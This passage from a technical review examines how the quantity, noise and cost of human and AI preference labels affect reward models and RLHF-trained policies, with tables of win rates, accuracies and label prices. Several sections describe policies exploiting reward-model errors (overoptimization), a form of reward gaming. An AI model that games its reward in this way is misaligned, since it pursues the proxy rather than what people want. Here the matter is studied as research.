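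This is roughly the result to expect if the KL budget, rather than the amount of data, limited the gain. The researchers held the KL divergence at 10 for the happy style and 6 for the descriptive one, and the natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.5. But the constants in the law are too uncertain for this to be a real test, and recognising a happy sentence may take few examples. In a simulated version of the happy task, with a KL target of 8, a policy trained on 20,000 to 60,000 labels did nearly as well as one trained directly on the true reward.

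The results for summarization were much less regular. The table shows how often people preferred summaries from the policy trained on 60,000 labels, most of them collected on the policy's own outputs as it improved.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Policy trained on 60,000 labels, all for the starting model's summaries | 64% | 65% |

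Each figure comes from 1,024 texts, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points, too small to explain why the policy with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 on Reddit posts. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat each run with human labels, so variation between training runs is a likelier cause. If so, that variation is large enough to hide a real benefit from doubling the data or produce an apparent one.

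### Fresh comparisons

The last row of the table compares two ways of collecting the same number of labels. In the offline version, people judged only summaries from the starting model. In the online version, they judged the current policy's summaries during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. People preferred the online policy for 64% of Reddit posts according to Ziegler and colleagues' results table, but 71% according to their introduction. Online collection made no difference for the style tasks, where the policy needed little data.

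A 64% to 36% advantage is not much larger than the odd 60% to 40% result in the row above, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. The evidence is somewhat stronger because online collection won by a similar margin on both kinds of text.

Bai and colleagues' experiment with equal-sized datasets supports the same conclusion, since people preferred the policy whose comparisons came from all three stages. An earlier version had given the policy with newer comparisons about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers made these equal. They could not control for differences between annotators, and they expect that their crowdworkers improved during the project. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better labels instead of newer responses.

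Newer responses should help because labels on them correct the reward model where the policy is about to exploit it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final reward rises by

βd log k

On this estimate, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The benefit is larger when β is large, meaning the reward model is easy to exploit. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances in d can be summed across rounds.

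Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, each with new labels for 1,000 prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a much smaller policy. Overoptimization shrank over the rounds but did not disappear. For most methods, the gains faded after the third round, which roughly matches logarithmic growth in k.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than keeping only the newest labels or sampling from all rounds to hold the total constant. It also raised the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 4,000, across the range where Gao and colleagues' reward models began to work. A good part of the benefit may therefore have come from having more comparisons, and a developer who discards old labels after each round would lose that part.

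The largest reported reduction in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on simulated labels from a much larger reward model, with one comparison per prompt. The offline method collected 200,000 comparisons between the starting policy's responses. The best online method, which updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, matched the offline result with fewer than 20,000.

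This does not contradict the √log M law, because the developer in that theory chooses all the pairs in advance, and the paper leaves adaptive collection to future work. Besides using fresh responses, the online method estimated how uncertain the reward model was about each response and used this to decide which ones to compare. It also made a small adjustment to the training rule that stopped the policy from collapsing, as it had in earlier online methods. The tenfold saving reflects all these changes together. Earlier work on choosing comparisons reported twofold to fivefold savings.

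Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion. The experiment stopped at 200,000 comparisons, so the projection assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape as the dataset grows 5,000 times larger.

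## How label noise and reward-model accuracy affect the trained policy

Cleaner labels are worth paying for only if they lead to a better policy, but most experiments on label noise measure only its effect on the reward model. Gao, Alon and Metzler measured its effect on the policy. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter language model on each of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. The fine-tuned model wrote eight responses to every prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on people's choices for the same task, picked the better response in each pair. The researchers corrupted 5% to 50% of these labels, trained the policy on them with DPO, and used the gold model again to measure how often the trained policy beat the fine-tuned model it started from.

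### Win rates from 5% to 50% noise

The experiments used three kinds of label noise. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise divides the gap between the two gold scores by a temperature and draws the label from the resulting Bradley-Terry probability, so mistakes are more likely when the scores are close. Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each gold score before comparing them, which produces labels much like those from an imperfect reward model.

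Adding 10 percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The paper's headline figure, a 30-point loss from 10 points of noise, therefore applies only to the noisiest part of the range. If OpenAI's summary labels had about 17% noise, as the labelers' agreement rate implies, they were in the range where added noise had the smaller effect.

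Policies trained with 45% label noise still beat the model they started from on more than half the prompts. At 50% noise, where the labels carry no information, the win rate fell below half, so training on random preferences made the policies somewhat worse.

The (1 − 2e)² rule predicts a curve of this shape. Going from 10% to 20% noise is equivalent to halving the dataset about 0.8 times. Going from 30% to 40% is equivalent to halving it twice, as is going from 40% to 45%, and at 50% the labels carry no information. If policy quality depends roughly on the logarithm of the amount of data, each extra point of noise should hurt more than the one before.

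The large dataset probably also helped at 45% noise. If each of the 93,000 entries in the summary training set supplied four pairs, there were about 370,000 comparisons, equivalent to about 3,700 clean ones. A developer with 10,000 comparisons at the same noise rate would have the equivalent of only 100 clean ones, and could not count on the same tolerance to noise.

At any given noise rate, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. This is surprising, because an error on a near-tie should do less harm than an error on an easy pair. One possible reason is that a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one in a win rate. Another is that the kinds of noise become more alike as the rate rises. On the summaries, 20% stochastic noise required a temperature of 0.9, which mislabels 3% of pairs with a gold gap of 3 and 25% of pairs with a gap of 1. Reaching 40% required a temperature of 3.9,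 which raises those error rates to 32% and 44%, so the noise is similar to flipping 40% of all labels at random. None of the three kinds consistently favors one type of response, such as longer ones, so the experiment doesn't show how that sort of error affects a policy.

### Regularization and filtering

Gao, Alon and Metzler tried two standard ways to stop a model from fitting noise. A stronger KL penalty did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate, which makes sense because random label flips already have the effect of a stronger penalty. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly lowered the win rate.

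Filtering out pairs on which the gold model's confidence was below a threshold worked better. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but raised the win rate at every level of stochastic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance. Filtering didn't help against random flips at any threshold.

The difference arises because the filter measures confidence only by the gap between the two gold scores. A threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs with a gap above 1.39, whether or not the label is correct. The filter therefore removes near-ties, where stochastic and Gaussian noise cause most of their errors, but random flips are just as common among the pairs that remain. A developer has no gold model and would have to estimate the gaps with an ordinary reward model, so the gains would probably be smaller in practice. However, a developer can also check whether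 a label contradicts the reward model's prediction. This can catch random flips, and the filter did not do it.

### Larger models and other losses

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out how much random flipping DPO and similar methods can tolerate. In their theory, the model chooses between two possible answers to each prompt. Prompts that call for one answer form a cluster in the model's internal representation, and prompts that call for the other form a second cluster. If the clusters are far enough apart, a limited amount of training on N labels leaves almost no errors on new prompts, provided the noise rate is below

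½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed and C is a constant. For a given γ, the number of labels needed therefore grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as in the rule for the value of a noisy label. Going from 20% to 40% noise takes about nine times as much data.

Im and Li tested this on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using sets of statements that probe a model's attitudes. Accuracy held up to a higher noise rate on a set whose two clusters were far apart than on a set about the desire to remove safety precautions, whose clusters were close. On both sets, an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model tolerated noise best and the 3-billion one worst, which matches how well each model separated the clusters. A better starting model may therefore need fewer labels at the same noise rate. However, the tests measured only which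 of two given answers the model preferred, not the quality of its own answers.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the human labels in OpenAI's summary task and Anthropic's helpfulness data, then trained models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on the data. They also trained reward models and used each one to pick the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 compared the responses from both methods with those from the starting model. The table averages the win rates over both models and both datasets.

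| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| IPO | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.9% |
| DPO with the subtractive correction | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| "Unbiased" DPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |
| Best-of-20, ordinary reward model | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Best-of-20, "unbiased" reward model | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

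IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared distance from a fixed target gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so widening the gap past the target increases the loss. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.

The flips added to the annotators' own errors. If 17% of the summary labels were already wrong, the three columns have total noise of about 17%, 30% and 43%. Ordinary DPO lost 7 points when 20% of the labels were flipped and another 10 when 40% were. This decline is gentler than the one Gao, Alon and Metzler found at high noise, perhaps because the noise range here ends near the point where their curve became steep.

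In this experiment, unbiased DPO with 20% of labels flipped beat ordinary DPO with none flipped by 8 points, so the choice of loss mattered more than that much label noise. In one case, best-of-20 probably did worse than picking a response at random would have. With 40% of the helpfulness labels flipped, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ordinary reward model picked responses that won only 43.9% of the time.

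The unbiased loss is

loss = −log [(exp(gap) + a) / (exp(gap) + 1)], with a = e/(1 − e)

The fraction equals (e + (1 − 2e)P)/(1 − e), where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. Apart from the constant 1 − e in the denominator, this is the correction that Christiano and colleagues had already used in 2017. Wang and colleagues apply it to DPO as well and show which labels affect training most. At e = 0.2, a label has the most effect when the model scores the rejected response slightly higher, at a gap of −0.69.

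Some of the improvement in DPO probably has little to do with noise. With no added flips, the unbiased loss raised DPO's win rate by 9.6 points but the reward model's by only 2.3, although both trained on the same human labels. IPO, which makes no assumption about noise, also beat DPO by 4.8 points. These changes may just limit overfitting in DPO. The unbiased loss more clearly helps against noise in the reward models, where its advantage grew to 8.5 points with 40% of labels flipped.

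A developer has to choose the assumed noise rate, a, without knowing the true one. Wang and colleagues prove that setting a too high is safe, but the proof assumes that one response in every pair is certainly better. If people's preferences on a pair split 73 to 27 and there are no labeling errors, assuming 20% noise would double the learned gap from 1 to about 2. If the true split were more lopsided than 80 to 20, training would keep widening the gap without limit. As with relabeling, the policy then learns an exaggerated version of the majority's preference.

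With 8-billion-parameter models and no added label flips, the unbiased loss raised DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback from 65.4% to 74.3% for a Llama model and from 56.3% to 60.6% for a Qwen model. IPO did nearly as well with the Llama model, at 72.7%.

### What accuracy predicts in the simplest case

Many experiments on noise and dataset size report only pairwise accuracy, so their practical value depends on how well accuracy predicts policy quality. Meta's Llama 2 team wrote that, everything else being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model.

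This is true for best-of-N if the reward model's errors are simple. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, assume independent, normally distributed errors, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. They computed the link between accuracy and overoptimization numerically, but it has a short formula. Compared with a perfect reward model, best-of-N achieves this share of the possible gain:

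sin(π × (accuracy − ½))

The share is 31% at an accuracy of 60%, 59% at 70%, 81% at 80% and 95% at 90%. (Accuracy here means agreement with the true order, not with noisy human labels.)

Wen and colleagues trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the share of training labels the researchers flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold model for the other nine. For each of the 90 pairings, the researchers measured the policy's gain as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The correlation between reward-model accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

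Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. In some combinations, the gold reward barely fell during optimization, as assumed in the formula. In others it clearly fell, which independent errors can't explain.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose the policy writes ten summaries of the beach post, with true rewards of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. They form 45 pairs. Reward model X swaps neighboring summaries, ranking the 9 above the 10, the 7 above the 8, and so on. Reward model Y ranks everything correctly except the summary with a true reward of 5, which it puts first, perhaps because it is the longest. Each model gets 5 of the 45 pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 89%.

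Best-of-10 with X returns the summary worth 9. With Y it returns the one worth 5, which is below the 5.5 average for a random choice. The gap is much smaller in best-of-2, where the policy writes only two of these summaries. The returned summary is then worth 7.2 on average with X, 7.0 with Y, and 7.3 with a perfect reward model. Y's mistake matters more as N grows because the overrated summary is more likely to be among the samples.

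A third model might rank the summary worth 6 last and order the rest correctly. It also gets five pairs wrong, but best-of-10 still returns the best summary.

This example suggests choosing test pairs to match the strength of the optimization, and Wen and colleagues found evidence that supports this. Accuracy better predicted the result of best-of-N when the test pairs compared mid-quality responses with poor ones, and the result of PPO when they compared excellent responses with mid-quality ones. PPO ran without a KL penalty and moved the policy further, so its result depended more on how the reward model ranked the best responses.

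The test is also more realistic when the reward model has to choose among several responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses sets of four responses, only one of which is good. A reward model that ordered each pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would find the good response only 51% of the time. Scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-N results. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark scores also gave a 13-billion-parameter policy larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

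Benchmark scores were less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that policies could turn out much worse when the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark. A developer who picks the top reward model from a public ranking could therefore end up with a worse policy than one who trains a reward model from the policy's own base model.

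### Reward variance and the speed of training

For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In reinforcement learning, the distances between the scores matter too, because training makes a response more probable according to how far its score is above the policy's average. If all the likely responses score almost the same, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in the reward model's scores for the policy's own responses. Cutting this variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time.

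One experiment used six reward models to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and measured the true gain with a gold reward model. Five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth was the gold model with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order, which reduced their variance. It had perfect accuracy, but it improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's responses correctly. After one pass over the prompts, the true gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

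The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because it depends on the one that the researchers had deliberately flattened. Among the other five, the more accurate a reward model was on the policy's own responses, the higher its variance. Accuracy on other models' responses was misleading, because the reward model that was most accurate on those, at 76%, was the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies, which tended to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

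Variance mainly affects how fast the policy improves at first. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached the same true reward with a smaller KL divergence. Higher variance may therefore help more than accuracy in a short training run, but a longer run needs accuracy.

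Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, argue most strongly that more accurate reward models don't always produce better policies. They trained three small language models to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by using reward models from different stages of training, which for factuality ranged from 64% to 77% accurate. In all three tasks, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

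The experiment is too limited to show that the paradox is general. It used one dataset with 3,853 training examples, and the judges were three other reward models with accuracies of only 70% to 78%, about the same as the best reward models under test. Chen and colleagues also looked for the best result across many combinations of accuracy and training time. Even if accuracy had no effect, the best result would rarely come from the most accurate reward model. Reward variance might explain part of the pattern. For relevance and completeness, the reward models that produced the best policies gave more varied rewards than the most accurate models did, but for factuality they gave less varied ones.

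### Errors that help the policy

A reward model's mistake can even speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simple policy in which changing the probability of one response teaches it nothing about the others. The policy's preference for a response grows at a rate equal to

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

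The probability of a common, mediocre response can therefore grow much faster than that of a rare, excellent one. Suppose the excellent response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, the mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82. The preference for the mediocre response grows at a rate of 0.16, and the preference for the excellent one at 0.0018, about 90 times more slowly. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, so it has little chance to learn about the excellent one. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy would move straight towards the excellent one.

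Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can reduce the time the policy needs to get close to the highest possible reward by an arbitrarily large amount. A developer who can't train for long might still prefer the correct reward, which quickly takes the policy to 0.8.

Other errors make no difference, such as misordering two responses that both score below the policy's average, because training usually makes both less likely anyway. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that ignores a mistake when the wrongly preferred response scores below that average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, measuring the true gain with a gold model. The new measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative.

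### Policies judged by people

These studies used reward models to judge the policies, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used people. The researchers used nine well-known reward models to each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response as the winner with another as the loser. They then used DPO to train a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each reward model's comparisons, and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

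The researchers also ran the reward models through their own set of tests, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Plain pairwise accuracy on earlier human votes predicted the policies' ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true value is probably lower than 0.77, which was the best result from many combinations of measure and topic. The policies also differed little in quality. Their ratings imply that the best would beat the worst only about 56% of the time, and four of the nine rated slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error. Both the accuracy test and the final ratings used votes from Chatbot Arena, so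 the result is good evidence for testing a reward model on the preferences of the people who will use the policy, but weaker evidence that accuracy on other test sets predicts policy quality.

| Study | How the reward models differed | How the policy used them | Correlation between accuracy and policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Share of training labels flipped | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
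| Wen and colleagues | Share of training labels flipped | Reinforcement learning | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | Developer, size and training data | DPO | 0.77 |
| Razin and colleagues | Source of the training responses; one deliberately flattened | Reinforcement learning | −0.28 on the policy's own responses |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 models with a wide range of benchmark scores | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

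Wen and colleagues probably found high correlations because their reward models shared a base model and a training set, so random noise was the only deliberate difference. Reward models from different developers can make different kinds of mistakes at the same accuracy, as X and Y do. A developer who only adds labels or removes random errors is closer to Wen and colleagues' situation, and can reasonably expect higher accuracy to improve the policy. If the developer also switches to new annotators or a new base model, accuracy is a much less reliable guide to whether the policy will improve.

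A reward model's average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in one category. Frick and colleagues split their human votes into categories such as mathematics, coding and hard prompts. Accuracy best predicted the trained policies' ratings, with a correlation of 0.80, when they scored each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. If so, adding labels in the reward model's worst category may help more than spreading the same number across all categories.

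## Estimating the return on one more label

The fit by Bai and colleagues gives the accuracy a reward model gains from more labels, and the (1 − 2e)² rule converts noisy labels into an equivalent number of clean ones. If nothing else about the labels matters, the two combine into one formula:

accuracy ≈ constant + 0.015 ln(D × (1 − 2e)²) + 0.007 ln P

D is the number of comparisons, e is the noise rate and P is the number of parameters in the reward model. The logarithms are almost certainly natural, because elsewhere in the paper Bai and colleagues write log(64) as about 4.2.

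### More labels, cleaner labels or a larger model

Adding 1,000 comparisons to a dataset of 8,000 raises accuracy by 0.18 points, while adding them to a dataset of 80,000 raises it by 0.02 points. Lowering the noise rate by one percentage point raises accuracy as much as collecting about 7% more labels when the rate is 20%, and 10% more when it is 30%.

Cutting noise from 20% to 10% multiplies the number of clean-equivalent labels by 0.64/0.36, or 1.78. That adds about 0.9 points, slightly less than doubling the dataset does. Cutting noise from 30% to 20% multiplies the number by 2.25 and adds 1.2 points. The table compares these gains with those from a larger reward model, using Bai and colleagues' fit for helpfulness and Stiennon and colleagues' rates for summaries.

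| Starting noise | Fit | Twice as many labels | Noise 10 points lower | Reward model twice as large | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | More labels |
| 20% | Summaries | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Larger model |
| 30% | Helpfulness | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Cleaner labels |
| 30% | Summaries | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | Larger model |

With a fixed budget, it is better to buy labels that provide more information per dollar, measured as (1 − 2e)² divided by the price of a label, where e is the noise rate. A label with 10% noise is therefore worth up to 1.78 times the price of one with 20% noise, and a perfect label is worth up to 2.8 times the price of the one with 20% noise. These limits rise if the pairs also cost money. If producing a pair costs as much as the noisier label, the limit of 1.78 becomes 2.56.

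### What labels cost

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports that 2,000 comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk cost $720, or $0.36 each. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated $0.67 for a summary comparison from Google Cloud's list price for annotation. In *HRLAIF* (2024), having three annotators label a pair cost ¥6.3, or about $0.30 per label. Stiennon and colleagues' 65,000 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took an average of at least 1.8 minutes and would have cost at least $0.55 at $18 an hour, the wage in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023).

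The price of a careful label depends heavily on what the annotator has to do. Annotators for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compared about 90 pairs of code an hour at €14 an hour, or €0.16 a pair. When they also had to give a rationale, they compared an estimated 6 pairs an hour at about €15 an hour, or €2.50 a pair. On harder material, reading takes most of the time. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to a difficult query, and only 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked.

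Expert wages vary too. The legal experts who checked *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal benchmark, earned about $30 an hour. At 419 seconds per comparison, a label would cost $3.49 from an expert at that wage and $2.10 from a crowdworker at $18 an hour.

AI labels are usually far cheaper. Lee and colleagues put a GPT-4 label at $0.06, including a second judgement with the responses in reverse order. The 2024 project that paid Turk workers $0.36 also bought about 50,000 ChatGPT comparisons for $100, or $0.002 each. Frontier models can still cost as much as people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, whereas in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) the ordinary GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. (Both tasks were classification, so a preference label might cost more.)

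### The formula with prices

Dividing each label's price by (1 − 2e)² gives the cost of buying as much information as one clean label provides. The noise rates below are assumptions. For the summaries, they are close to the rates that the agreement formula gives for *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, where human annotators matched the reference human labels 69% of the time and ChatGPT matched people 63% of the time.

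| Label | Price | Assumed noise | Cost per clean-equivalent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker, short summaries | $0.36 | 20% | $1.00 |
| ChatGPT, short summaries | $0.002 | 30% | $0.01 |
| Crowdworker, hard question | $2.10 | 20% | $5.82 |
| Expert, hard question | $3.49 | 10% | $5.46 |

On hard questions, an expert who halves the noise is slightly better value than a crowdworker if both take the same time. This stops being true once the expert earns more than $32 an hour, which is 1.78 times the crowdworker's wage, and many lawyers, doctors and engineers charge more than that.

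More elaborate quality control is harder to justify this way. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required three to five independent annotators per sample, each of whom wrote a justification of one or two sentences. At €2.50 per annotation, one finished label would cost €7.50 to €12.50, over 20 times the Turk price. Even eliminating 20% random noise wouldn't justify that price. The expense makes sense only if these annotators catch errors that cheaper annotators share, or if the task is so demanding that cheap labels aren't available.

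A larger reward model costs little by comparison. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 80,000 comparisons, at 1,000 tokens per response, therefore takes about 47 hours on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or $140 at $3 an hour. Scoring a million responses during reinforcement learning, as many as Stiennon and colleagues used, adds about $290.

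Going from 35 to 70 billion parameters would therefore cost a little over $200. Under the helpfulness fit, that would improve accuracy as much as 31,000 more labels, which would cost $11,000 from Turk workers. Under the summary fit, it would match about 169,000 more labels, which would cost $61,000. Under both fits, a larger model gains more accuracy per dollar than more labels do, at least until the developer runs out of larger base models or the memory to run them, and after that the choice between more labels and cleaner ones matters.

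### Checking the estimate

Experiments with flipped labels can test the formula. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, reward models trained on UltraFeedback lost 5.3 points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped and 10.0 points when 40% were flipped. The formula predicts losses of only 1.5 and 4.8 points.

One explanation is that accuracy depends more steeply on the amount of data there than it did for Bai and colleagues. Cleaner labels and extra labels would then both be worth more than the formula implies, and the break-even price ratio of 1.78 would still hold. If the wrong labels reduced accuracy by more than the loss of information would, perhaps because the model memorised them, cleaner labels are worth more than 1.78 times the price.

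The coefficient for model size also looks out of date. Liu and colleagues trained reward models from the Qwen3 family on the same curated data, and their average over seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. That is 2.2 points per doubling, over four times Bai and colleagues' rate. Even their 1.7-billion model, at 75.2, beat the earlier 70-billion one, so better data made up for a 40-fold difference in size. (Benchmark averages and accuracy on a developer's own held-out labels are different scales, so the comparison of rates is loose.)

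A change in test-label noise can affect a reward model's score more than the improvement a developer is trying to measure. If noise falls from 20% to 10% in both the training and test labels, a model that scored 72% will score 79.3% even if it hasn't improved. This 7.3-point rise is eight times the gain the formula predicts from cleaner training data, so the developer has to test both versions of the model on the same test set.

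On a fixed test set with 20% noise, the predicted gain of 0.9 points corresponds to a 1.4-point rise in true accuracy, from 86.7% to 88.1%. In the simplest case, where errors are independent, the best-of-N formula predicts that the better labels would improve the policy only slightly, from 91% to 93% of the gain available from a perfect reward model.

### Where accuracy and policy quality part

Lee and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the estimate. Their AI labels matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while OpenAI's labelers matched each other on 72%. If errors were independent, an AI label would carry 1.6 times as much information as a human one, and the reward model trained on AI labels should have been about 0.7 points more accurate than the one trained on human labels. Instead, it was 5.1 points less accurate (74.2% against 79.3%). The test labels came from the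 same people as the human training labels, so both sets probably reflect the same habits.

That gap did not carry over to the policies. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. When they compared the two policies directly, they chose each equally often. By the formula, raising accuracy by 5.1 points takes 30 times as many labels, but here that difference in accuracy did not lead to a policy that people found noticeably better.

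Lee and colleagues also compared two sets of AI labels that matched human judgement 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. According to the formula, the better labels should raise reward-model accuracy by 0.2 points. The reward model trained on them was instead 3.7 points less accurate, yet people preferred its policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

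Bai and colleagues found that, during policy training, their reward model predicted considerably larger improvements than crowdworkers then reported. Much of the difference arose because the prompts used to measure the reward model's score were unlike the crowdworkers' own conversations.

The value of a label also depends on how the developer uses it. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used 500 human labels to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, then used the classifier to label up to 50,000 more pairs for DPO. The resulting policies did about as well as policies trained directly on 1,000 to 2,500 human labels, so each human label was worth two to five used directly. Five models with up to 14 billion parameters, asked to judge HH-RLHF pairs themselves, agreed with the human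 labels only about as often as expected by chance, so their judgments were useless as a substitute for human labels.

Choosing pairs differently can also help. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons whose winner is the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons with a smaller N when labels are cheap.

### One experiment with a fixed budget

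In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the return on a dollar directly. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic preference data, first by imitating the preferred responses and then with DPO. They priced a human example at $1.30, based on an earlier Anthropic project, and a synthetic one at $0.010 for helpfulness and $0.019 for summaries. The synthetic price covers writing the prompt and both responses, and having an open model vote 32 times on each pair.

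Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which performance levelled off or fell slightly. Human data barely helped in the same range, since $1,000 bought only 769 examples. At $13,000, human data from HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but human data never overtook synthetic data on summaries.

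The plateau contradicts the formula, under which every tenfold increase in labels should add 3.5 points of accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau to the quality of the synthetic data, all of which came from one generator and one judge. The (1 − 2e)² rule doesn't account for mistakes that all the labels share.

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B also show how badly the formula can fail for small datasets. Before training, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time.

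| Human examples | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The first $300 spent on data lowered performance, and recovering the loss took about $7,800. From 3,000 examples on, each doubling of the dataset added 11 points, as a logarithmic law would predict.

The experiment doesn't isolate the value of a label. The human and synthetic datasets had different prompts and responses, and the policies learned from imitating those responses as well as from the preferences. The win rates also came from a language model's judgments. The model agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but this was checked on only 50 comparisons per task. The comparison also depends on the price of human data, since at $0.36 per example the same budgets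 would have covered 3.6 times as much of it.

### The missing experiment

A direct measurement would test every combination of dataset size and annotator type. Crowdworkers, experts and an AI judge would label the same pairs, so that only the labels differed. Researchers would train reward models on, say, 2,500 to 40,000 comparisons from each source, train a policy against each reward model, and have people judge the policies.

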